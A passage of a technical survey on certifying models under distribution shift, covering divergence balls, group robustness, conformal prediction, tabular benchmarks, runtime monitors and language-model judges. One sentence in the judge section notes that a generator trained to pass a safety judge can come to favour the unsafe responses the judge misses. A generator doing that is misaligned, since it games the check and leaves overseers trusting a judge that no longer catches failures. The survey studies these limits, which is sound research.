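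A second experiment compared three rules for scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had the lowest average cost, but a simple classical rule had slightly higher stability (0.236 compared with 0.225). The classical rule was also more robust under five specific simulated changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals.

### Combining movement and reweighting

A KL measure cannot measure a shift to inputs outside the original distribution's support. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets a shift both move inputs and reweight them. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ multiply the penalties for movement and reweighting, respectively, and setting either weight to infinity rules out the corresponding change. The stability is the lowest total penalty at which the average loss reaches the limit.

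The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two models. The table gives the size of the shift needed to bring each model to a 5% failure rate. Movement is measured by squared distance and reweighting by KL divergence, and the weight on the permitted kind of change is set to 1.

| Model | Reweighting only | Movement only |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1%, all other inputs 2 from failure | 0.041 | 0.16 |
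| Fails on 0.2%, another 4.8% only 0.1 from failure | 0.114 | 0.0005 |

The second model is nearly three times as stable under reweighting but more than 300 times less stable under movement. Blanchet and colleagues found a similar reversal for neural networks that predict income, public health insurance and death from COVID-19. Networks trained on adversarially moved inputs were more stable when movement was lightly penalised, and those trained to emphasise high losses were more stable when reweighting was.

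For neural networks, the calculation uses gradient ascent to search for harmful movements, so the reported stability can be too high and is not a certificate.

Blanchet and colleagues also changed one feature at a time to find weaknesses. Two income models were unusually sensitive to the feature marking a person as American Indian. Accuracy for the worst-served racial group was also low, at 72% for the neural network compared with 82% overall. Training against changes in that one feature raised the worst group's accuracy more than training against changes in all racial features. Using the measure this way doesn't require predicting how large a future shift will be.

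### What the reader still has to judge

Deciding whether to deploy a model requires a view of how large the future shift could be. A model stays within its loss limit throughout a ball of radius η if η is below the breaking radius, and exceeds it somewhere in the ball if η is above. Reporting the breaking radius therefore leaves the reader to choose η. Namkoong and colleagues argue, correctly, that people can judge a tolerable loss more easily than the size of a distribution shift, but a reader given a stability of 0.64 must still decide whether that is large enough to cover the future shift.

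They compare their approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, where the link became credible because only an unrealistic amount of hidden confounding could have explained it away. Scientists in that debate could ask whether an unrecorded hormone was likely to have so strong an effect. It is harder to judge whether a KL divergence is realistic, because the number has no everyday meaning on its own.

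A reader can sometimes choose between two models without settling on an exact radius. Plotting each model's worst-case risk against the radius shows where their ranking changes, if it does. In the health survey, LightGBM was the least stable model at every threshold the researchers tried, so rejecting it did not depend on the exact threshold. In the earlier Wasserstein example, one model fails on 1% of inputs but has many others near failure, and another fails on 2%. The first is better only up to a radius of about 0.001, so the reader only has to judge whether the future shift will be larger than that.

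Describing the breaking shift itself also helps, because a doctor can more easily judge whether home visits are likely to triple than whether a divergence of 0.64 is likely. But even if the doctor considers that shift impossible, a slightly larger, plausible shift might also break the model.

Comparing a radius with the distances measured for known shifts helps show how large it is. A classifier with a 1% failure rate and a limit of 5% has a breaking radius of 0.081 in half chi-square. The new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets were meant to reproduce the originals, but differ from them by at least 0.05. That is more than 60% of the classifier's breaking radius, and a shift that nobody was trying to prevent could easily be larger.

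## Narrower sets and results on real shifts

A ball usually contains many distributions that no real change would produce. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, calls the choice of ambiguity set arbitrary and mostly a matter of mathematical convenience. For example, when a robust model was trained on Californian census data, accuracy on its worst-case distribution was low even for California, and that distribution did not match real data from other states. In another test, tree models trained on the worst case over a KL ball did better in the worst of 50 target states, but their accuracy across all the states fell a lot.

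Several methods narrow the set, but each relies on knowledge that a plain ball does not require.

### Reweighting known groups

To reweight groups instead of single cases, Hu and colleagues ask the user to sort the data, for example by class label or by the place of collection. Only the mix of groups may then change, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. At small radii, the earlier formula for half chi-square then applies to the group risks:

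> worst-case risk = average risk + √(2ρ) · (standard deviation of the group risks).

Suppose a model reads scans from four equally busy hospitals and fails on 1% of scans at three hospitals and 5% at the fourth. The average failure rate is 2%, and the standard deviation across hospitals is 1.7 percentage points. At radius 0.1, the worst-case failure rate is 2.8%, compared with 8.3% if every scan could be reweighted separately.

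The lower figure depends on the assumption that nothing changes within a hospital. If the fourth hospital buys a new scanner and its failure rate rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 5.75%, twice the certified rate. The distance between the old and new mixes is still zero, because the mix of hospitals has not changed.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the groups were either classes or subcategories within them. Compared with ordinary training, training against the worst mix of groups lowered the worst-mix error in 11 of 12 comparisons but raised the average error in 11 of the 12. The table gives four of these comparisons.

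| Data set and groups | Average error, ordinary | Average error, group-robust | Worst-mix error, ordinary | Worst-mix error, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Letter, subcategories | 17.5% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| MNIST, subcategories | 13.3% | 17.3% | 22.6% | 19.9% |

These results show that the training works when the shift has the assumed form. The test shifts were reweightings of held-out data within the same ambiguity set, so the experiments cannot show how often real shifts have that form.

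Group DRO drops the radius and minimises the loss on the worst group in a list fixed in advance. In the hospital example the worst case is 5%, and this bound holds for every possible mix of the four hospitals. An evaluator has to test each group separately, and it may be hard to collect enough cases for a small group. The guarantee does not cover a group missing from the list unless that group is a mixture of listed ones.

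*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports that naive group DRO fails for networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Once the average training loss is close to zero, every group's training loss is too, so group DRO can barely reduce the worst group's loss any further. The network can still do badly on new cases from a small group, so the paper stresses regularisation.

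### Separating inputs from labels

An operator often has inputs from the new setting but no labels. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, use these inputs to estimate how the input distribution has changed, and use the ball only for changes in the distribution of labels given the input. They assume that for almost every input x, the new distribution of labels given x is within f-divergence ρ of the old one. The input distribution may change by any amount, provided the new one puts no weight on inputs that the old one never produces.

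The method builds prediction sets in three steps.

1. Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Its odds give an estimate of each input's likelihood ratio.
2. Weight the scores of the labelled calibration cases by these ratios.
3. Take a quantile of the weighted scores at a level above the target coverage, to allow for changes in the labels.

The level in step 3 comes from the coin-flip formula. Let g(β) be the lowest coverage that any distribution within ρ can produce when the nominal coverage is β. At a single input with nominal coverage β(x), coverage after the shift is at least g(β(x)). Because g is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

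> coverage after both shifts ≥ g(coverage after the input shift alone).

For 90% coverage at a KL radius of 0.01, the weighted quantile must have a level of about 93.7%.

Ai and Ren compare this with the joint ball of Cauchois and colleagues, which must cover both kinds of change. For KL, the radius of the joint ball is ρ plus the divergence between the input distributions. The paper's simulation has 50 input features, and the means of two of them move by η in opposite directions. The next table shows how small the nominal miss rate must be to keep 90% coverage.

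| η | Radius of the joint ball | Miss rate allowed, joint ball | Miss rate allowed, separate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.006% | 6.3% |

With 1,000 calibration cases, no finite threshold is high enough for a miss rate of 0.006%, so the joint method returns infinitely long intervals. The separate treatment achieved almost exactly 90% coverage at the correct radius. The test was demanding because the simulated label shift was nearly the worst in the ball. It multiplied the weight on the 6.3% of labels farthest from their predicted values by 1.59, which raises the miss rate from 6.3% to 10%.

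The guarantee weakens if the likelihood ratios or the radius are wrong. With estimated ratios, coverage can fall short under the theorem by up to an amount proportional to their average error. In the example, ratios that are off by 0.1 on average could lower coverage by about 6 percentage points. A second version of the method also models the scores given the inputs, and its shortfall depends on the product of the two estimation errors, plus a term for the sample size. Unlabelled data cannot reveal that the radius is too small. With sets built for ρ = 0.01 and a true label shift of 0.05, coverage could drop to about 85%.

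Ai and Ren ran three further tests with a target coverage of 80%. The first used semi-synthetic data on students, with two relevant features hidden. The second used census data for New York to predict whether people in South Dakota earn more than $50,000 a year. The third used data from an original study to predict how willing people in a replication study were to share COVID-19 headlines. In all three, ordinary conformal sets and sets that corrected only for the shift in inputs covered less than 80%. Sets from the joint ball covered far more than 80%, while those from the separate treatment stayed close to the target over a wide range of radii. The last two tests involved real shifts, which makes the result more persuasive, but Ai and Ren tried radii from 0.005 to 0.04 instead of choosing one beforehand.

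### Intersecting balls around several sources

Sometimes several imperfect sources describe the same target distribution. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) puts a ball around each source and keeps only the distributions that lie in all of them. The type of ball can depend on what is wrong with the source. A Wasserstein ball of order infinity can suit bounded measurement noise, a total variation ball can suit outliers if its radius reflects their share of the data, and an order-2 Wasserstein ball can suit data from a slightly different population.

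Suppose two thermometers read 10 and 20 degrees, each is accurate to within 6 degrees, and a system fails below 8 or above 22 degrees. The first reading allows temperatures from 4 to 16 degrees and the second from 14 to 26, so neither rules out failure on its own. Together they place the temperature between 14 and 16 degrees, where the system is safe.

The bound behind the method splits the loss ℓ into functions g₁, …, g_K that add up to ℓ, one for each of the K balls. For any distribution in all the balls, the average of each gₖ is at most its worst case over ball k. Hence

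> worst-case risk over the intersection ≤ the sum over k of the worst case of gₖ over ball k.

In the example, let g₁ count failures from heat and g₂ failures from cold. The first thermometer rules out temperatures above 22 degrees and the second rules out temperatures below 8, so both terms are zero.

Şen and colleagues prove that the problem has an exact reformulation of this kind, in which only the linking functions connect the balls. Restricting those functions to affine ones gives a tractable upper bound. The size of known exact methods grows with the product of the sample sizes, whereas the size of the new method grows with their sum. For three sources of 1,000 samples each, the product is a billion and the sum is 3,000. The bound stayed close to the exact value wherever they could compute both. In an experiment with noisy moments and histograms, classifiers trained with the method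 had roughly half the suboptimality of those trained on a single ball. Certifying a neural network still requires an upper bound on each of the K worst cases, and over a Wasserstein ball that is the hard maximisation described earlier.

Every radius must be large enough, because one that is too small can exclude the true distribution. If the true temperature is 7 degrees, the first thermometer is within its stated accuracy but the second is not. The system then fails despite the combined certificate that it could not. The ball around the first reading alone would have included this case. Extra sources therefore narrow the set but add radii that could be too small. If each of five balls contains the target with 95% probability, the probability that all five do is only guaranteed to be at least 75%.

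An empty intersection would show that some radius is too small, but the radii can still be wrong if the balls do intersect. For order-2 Wasserstein balls, deciding whether the intersection is empty is NP-hard when the number of sources and the dimension can both grow.

### Robust training on real tabular data

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as hospital readmission and loan repayment. Each task has a real shift, for example to patients with a different type of insurance. The robust methods included training against chi-square balls, CVaR and known groups. The researchers tuned each method over 100 trials and chose the settings with the highest accuracy on the original distribution.

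No method consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. Accuracy before the shift and accuracy after it had a correlation of 0.81. Robust methods tended to narrow the gap between the two, but by lowering accuracy before the shift instead of raising it afterwards. A model that falls from 74% to 69% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 80% to 70%, but it is less accurate both before and after the shift.

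The comparison is somewhat uneven because the robust methods trained simple neural networks, while the strongest ordinary models were trees. Gardner and colleagues tried some robust objectives with more advanced networks and saw no qualitative change, though they call this test exploratory. The group methods also required knowing which variable would shift, and only ten tasks had data from enough groups. *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (2022), an earlier study by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, found that trees also perform well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

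The WhyShift benchmark, introduced in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), examines model type more directly. Its first version compared 22 algorithms in seven settings. Robust methods were competitive in three, including a shift from New York taxi rides to Bogotá rides, and did worse in the other four. They improved markedly when tuned on data from the target, but an operator facing an unknown shift cannot tune them this way.

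The 2025 revision covers 172 pairs of source and target distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Model type and settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. Most of the shifts changed the relation between inputs and labels, so an ambiguity set that lets only the inputs shift would have excluded them.

A missing feature can cause such a change. In one case study, models trained to predict income in California did worse in Puerto Rico, especially for educated people in jobs that depend on communication. The data did not record whether people spoke English well. Adding that feature improved all 22 algorithms in Puerto Rico, but made no significant difference when models trained in California were applied in South Dakota.

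*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 algorithms, five of them robust, on 7,650 shifts from one US state to another. Small neural networks that used a language model's representation of each row of data performed best. For predicting public health insurance coverage, retraining these networks on 32 labelled cases from the target state improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average and by 5.4 in the 500 hardest shifts. Those labels carry information about the target state that no ball around the source state's distribution contains. The study shares two authors and three census data sets with WhyShift, so it adds to that evidence but is not fully independent of it.

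Namkoong tested whether sets based on observed shifts do better, using a move from Nebraska to Louisiana, where the relation between income and insurance coverage changed most. Results varied a lot with which variables the sets allowed to shift. Choosing those variables well required data from Louisiana, so the approach helps with a future move only if the same variables shift again.

### Do real shifts fall inside certified balls?

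The benchmarks test whether training against a ball produces a more accurate model. Their disappointing results are partly expected, given the ranking result for pass-or-fail losses. These results do not make a certificate false, because a certificate only bounds the loss of a given model inside the ball. An evaluator can certify an ordinary tree model over a divergence ball as easily as a model trained against that ball.

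Only a distribution inside the ball with a loss above the certified bound would refute a certificate. Apart from sampling error, finding one would indicate a mistake in the proof, its assumptions or the code. Low accuracy in Puerto Rico does not refute a certificate for the ball around California unless Puerto Rico's distribution lies inside that ball.

A correct certificate may still be useless if the shifts that occur in practice lie outside every ball with an acceptable certified number. Published accuracy drops can partly test whether this happens. The coin-flip formula implies that a change of Δ in the failure rate requires a half chi-square distance of at least Δ²/(2p(1 − p)), which is never less than 2Δ². The table applies this bound to the tuned tree models in TableShift.

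| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy, percentage points | Half chi-square distance at least |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct, new schools | 34.5 | 0.24 |
| Loan repayment, different risk level | 22.6 | 0.10 |
| Public health insurance, disability status | 14.5 | 0.04 |
| Death in intensive care, insurance type | 6.3 | 0.008 |
| Income, different region | 1.3 | 0.0003 |

The shift to new schools lies well outside the ball of radius 0.1 used in earlier examples. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% across a ball large enough to include this shift, a model would need a nominal failure rate below about 0.44%, which is very hard to achieve when predicting a student's next answer. For the last three rows, the true distance could be much larger than the bound, so we cannot conclude from the table that these shifts lie inside the ball of radius 0.1. TableShift kept only tasks on which strong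 models lost accuracy, so its shifts may be more harmful than typical ones.

A fuller test would fix a radius in advance, certify a model on each source distribution and count how often its failure rate on the target exceeds the certificate. If the rate exceeds the certificate, the target must lie outside the ball, sampling error aside; otherwise, the target could be inside or outside. TableShift and WhyShift already contain the necessary labels, but neither reports this count. Weber et al. and Kumar et al. compared certificates with observed errors, but on shifts they had constructed. Ai and Ren's test on South Dakota comes closer, though they did not measure how far the labels had shifted. Even thousands of shifts between US states would provide less evidence than the same number of independent shifts, because they all involve the same 51 places.

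## Controllers, runtime monitors and language models

The shifts discussed so far change the distribution of single cases, such as photographs or patient records. A robot or a chatbot produces a sequence of states or words, and a small change at every step can add up to a large change in the whole sequence.

### A whole run as one input

As in the earlier bound for reachable sets, each input can be a complete run of the system. P might be the distribution of runs in a simulator and Q the distribution of real runs. However, the distance between P and Q tends to grow as runs get longer.

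Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) simulate the height of an F-16 aircraft in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. Independent normal noise disturbs the height at every time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the nominal runs and 3.5 feet in the shifted ones. The total variation distance between the nominal and shifted noise is about 0.07 at a single step and about 0.74 over the 106 steps of a run. A total variation ball of radius 0.74 lets a failure rate rise by up to 74 percentage points.

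### Monitoring a run before it ends

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by reducing each run to a single score. Their monitor predicts during a run whether the system will meet a requirement by the end. They write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on signals over time, such as "the height never falls below 60 feet". Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive when the run meets the requirement. For the height requirement, this value is the lowest height during the run minus 60 feet.

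The monitor works in three steps.

1. After 100 time steps, a neural network predicts the next five heights.
2. The monitor computes the robustness of the predicted run.
3. It subtracts a margin for prediction error and clears the run if the result is positive.

The margin is computed from simulated runs. Each run's score is its predicted robustness minus its true robustness, and the margin is the robust quantile of these scores described earlier. As before, the radius has to cover only the shift in the scores, which is never larger than the shift in the runs. In the F-16 example, the estimated distance between scores was 0.142. The theorem formally assumes a bound on the distance between runs. The 0.142 estimate is not such a bound, but the proof uses only the distance between scores.

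If δ is the permitted failure probability and ε the total variation distance, the margin is roughly the 1 − δ + ε quantile of the simulated scores. A finite margin requires ε < δ and at least (1 − δ + ε)/(δ − ε) simulated runs. The table applies this to δ = 20%. Its last two rows come from *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to drone swarms.

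| System | Change from nominal to shifted runs | Estimated distance between scores | Simulated runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Noise rises from 3 to 3.5 feet | 0.142 | 17 |
| Robot arm | Starting area moves 1 cm along each axis | 0.051 | 6 |
| One drone in a swarm of five | Reference speed falls from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 | 35 |
| Swarm of ten drones | The same | 0.145 | 18 |

The obstacle to a finite margin is usually the size of the shift, not the number of runs. Slowing the drones by less than 2% already gives a distance of 0.172. If the permitted failure probability is 10%, no amount of simulated data would give a finite margin for that shift.

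In the tests on the F-16 and the swarm of five drones, the robust margin reached the 80% target but the ordinary conformal margin did not. The swarm's requirement also covered communication between drones. On the robot arm, nearly 10% of the new starting positions lie outside the old area, so no KL or chi-square ball could contain the shift between runs.

Both papers also offer interpretable monitors, which bound every condition at every time step to indicate which part of a requirement may fail. These are more cautious than the direct monitors, and in the F-16 test they reached the target even without the robust correction. One version took 7.8 seconds to check a run of ten drones, compared with 0.09 seconds for the direct monitor.

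The researchers estimated the distances by smoothing the scores of nominal and shifted runs into two density curves and measuring the area between them. They used the estimates to validate the method, and they suggest treating the radius as a tuning parameter in practice. The F-16 estimate used 1,000 shifted runs. An operator who had those runs could calibrate an ordinary monitor on them and would not need a ball.

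The guarantee also averages over all runs, including those the monitor does not clear. Zhao and colleagues remark that a positive bound means the system meets the requirement with probability at least 80%, but this does not follow for the cleared runs alone. If the monitor clears half the runs, all its errors could be in that half, so up to 40% of the cleared runs could fail.

### Planning when conditions change

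Moving the centre of the ball closer to the new conditions reduces the radius needed. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vehicle that plans a path among other moving agents. The vehicle observes a quantity that describes current conditions, such as traffic density. A diffusion model trained on data from several conditions then generates synthetic prediction errors for the observed value. The ball has to cover only the difference between the generated errors and the real ones.

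The planner draws a region around each predicted position and keeps the vehicle out of all the regions. The experiments use a ball of order infinity, so its scaled radius is added to the size of each region. If the regions are valid and the planner finds a feasible path at every step, the vehicle stays safe for the whole run with the chosen probability.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in a simulated corridor with two other agents and ten sets of conditions, five of which the diffusion model had not seen in training. In all ten, the robust planners reached the 90% coverage target and had almost no collisions. A planner calibrated on one fixed distribution often violated the safety condition when it followed its initial plan throughout. Replanning at every step prevented many of these violations, even where the regions missed their coverage target.

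One can estimate the radius from a few runs under the new conditions or, if no such runs are available, from the most similar known conditions. One can also compute it with a formula based on the diffusion model's error. However, this formula bounds the order-2 Wasserstein distance, which can be much smaller than the order-infinity distance, so it does not by itself justify the radius of an order-infinity ball.

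The method may also be too slow at present, since each planning step takes up to half a second and the simulated steps are an eighth of a second apart. Other drivers may react to the vehicle's plan, which would make the shift depend on the controller. Rahaman and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### A fixed mean and covariance instead of a ball

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, much as Scarf did for the newsvendor. This set has no radius. For a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it contains the normal distribution, and also a distribution that equals 0 in 99% of cases and is equally likely to be 10 or −10 in the rest. But it excludes a normal distribution with mean 0.001. The set therefore allows large changes in the tails but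 none in the mean, so it would not cover the shift caused by a camera that brightens every image.

The verification relies on quadratic inequalities. Let s(x) be a quadratic function of the network's input and output that is positive when the output is unsafe. A ReLU with input u and output v satisfies v ≥ 0, v ≥ u and v(v − u) = 0. A semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle, combines such relations to prove that

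> s(x) ≤ q(x) for every input x,

where q is a quadratic function of the input alone. The worst-case CVaR of q over the set is also the solution of a semidefinite program. If it is at most zero at level α, then so is the CVaR of s, and the failure probability is at most α under every distribution in the set.

For some quadratics the worst case has a simple formula. If the squared length of x averages ½, the CVaR of that squared length at level α is at most ½ divided by α, because the worst α share of cases cannot contribute more than the whole average. Kishida uses this to compute an ellipse for the next state of a two-dimensional control system whose controller has three hidden neurons. The ellipses match those from an earlier method based on confidence regions, but the new method also handles sets with flat sides, which classification needs.

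The second test used a small digit classifier with 98% accuracy. Kishida drew inputs from six types of distribution, all with the mean and covariance of images of the digit six, and set α to 20%. With normal inputs, the classifier was always right, and its margin averaged 4.28 over the worst 20% of cases. With heavy-tailed Student's t inputs, it was right 94.3% of the time, but its margin averaged −0.09 over the worst 20%. A valid certificate that this average is never negative would rule out the Student's t result, so the test shows the danger of heavy tails more than it confirms a guarantee. The printed condition for classification also has the wrong sign, since it requires the correct class to score no higher than the others.

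### What a ball around a prompt distribution needs

For a language model, P could be the distribution of prompts, or of prompts paired with responses. Defining a Wasserstein ball around P requires a distance between texts. The number of changed words is easy to compute, but deleting "not" can reverse a request, while a harmless paraphrase may change every word. Distances between text embeddings may track meaning better, but they depend on the embedding model.

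The search around each sample is also hard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a prompt of 50 tokens has about 5 million variants that differ in one token and 12 trillion that differ in two. A certificate has to bound the loss on every variant that the transport cost makes relevant.

An f-divergence doesn't require a distance between texts, but it does require a limit on reweighting. Sometimes the system's design sets that limit. If an operator generates n responses to each prompt and shows only the one that a scoring model ranks highest, no response can become more than n times as likely, because each draw has the original probability of producing it. The shown responses are therefore distributed like a subpopulation that makes up at least 1/n of the original responses, and a failure rate of p rises to at most np. With p = 0.1% and n = 16, the limit is 1.6%, however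 bad the scoring model is. No similar mechanism limits how new users or attackers change the distribution of prompts.

### Robust preference training

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses that people have compared. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) places a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square ball around the distribution of this training data, because later users may have different preferences. The earlier methods WDPO and KLDPO added Wasserstein and KL balls to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

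Sahu and Wells develop a robust version of REBEL, a method that fits the change in a model's relative preference between two responses to the difference in their rewards. The robust version adds a gradient penalty for the Wasserstein ball, gives more weight to high-loss pairs for the KL ball, and solves a one-variable dual problem at each update for the chi-square ball. Under assumptions that include linear rewards and sufficiently varied data, the squared error in the d fitted parameters shrinks like d/n for n training examples, as it does without robustness. In three sets of experiments, the method outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods when the mix of preferences changed.

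The theorem describes how accurately training finds the robust solution, but it does not certify the finished model. An evaluator could certify that model by measuring its failure rate on fresh data and applying the coin-flip formula.

Preference training usually includes another KL term, which penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. This penalty limits how much the model's responses to given prompts change, but it does not protect against changes in the prompts or in people's preferences.

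### A certified judge and a changed generator

Some developers use a second language model as a judge that labels responses safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound such a judge's error rate using only its training data. They adapt an existing judge through a very small change to its weights, which in one case takes only 80 bits to store. Few possible changes are that short, so a low training error is unlikely to be luck. On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled examples, the best upper bounds on the error rates of the five judges they tested ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%, with 95% confidence.

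The guarantee covers one distribution of prompts and one generator, the model whose responses the judge checks. Lamb and colleagues state that the developer must recompute the guarantee after any change to the prompt distribution or to the generator's weights, system prompt or sampling method. They leave distribution shift out of scope.

The coin-flip formula can extend the result if someone can justify a radius. For the 16.9% certificate, the error rate in a half chi-square ball of radius 0.1 is at most 33.7%. In a KL ball, the bound reaches 100% at a radius of log(1/0.169), or about 1.78.

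A retrained generator can easily exceed the radius of 1.78. If the prompts stay the same, the KL divergence between the new and old distributions is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so small shifts add up, as with the F-16. For responses of 200 tokens, an average of 0.009 per token exceeds the radius. Training a generator to pass the judge is especially risky, because it can favour the unsafe responses that the judge misses.

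### A ball of tasks

In-context learning means that a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, consider an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around a distribution of tasks. Ma and colleagues had studied mild chi-square shifts in 2025. The new theorem gives, with high probability,

> worst-case risk ≤ nominal risk + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N,

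where N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the dimension of each attention head, a measure of the model's capacity. Zhang and colleagues checked the key derivations in the proof assistant Lean. They conclude that the tolerable radius grows like √m.

The setting is far simpler than a real language model. The model has a single layer of linear attention, and each task is a linear regression with d weights and normally distributed inputs, noise and weights. The model is trained to its optimum, where it performs ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the fitted weights towards zero.

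The formula for ridge regression does not contain m, so the actual risk there is the same for every m. The factor √(d/m) comes from an assumption in the proof about how sensitivity to the task scales with m. The bound can therefore hold without showing that a larger model is safer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters by flipping some labels in the prompt's examples. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 for the one with 1.5 billion and 0.59 for the one with 3 billion. They call the experiment a qualitative stress test because flipping labels does not correspond to a Wasserstein ball of tasks.

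The values above one half suggest that the test also measures how much a model relies on what it learned before the prompt. When most labels are wrong, a model that learned the task only from the examples would tend to answer incorrectly, so one that still answers correctly must be relying on that earlier learning.
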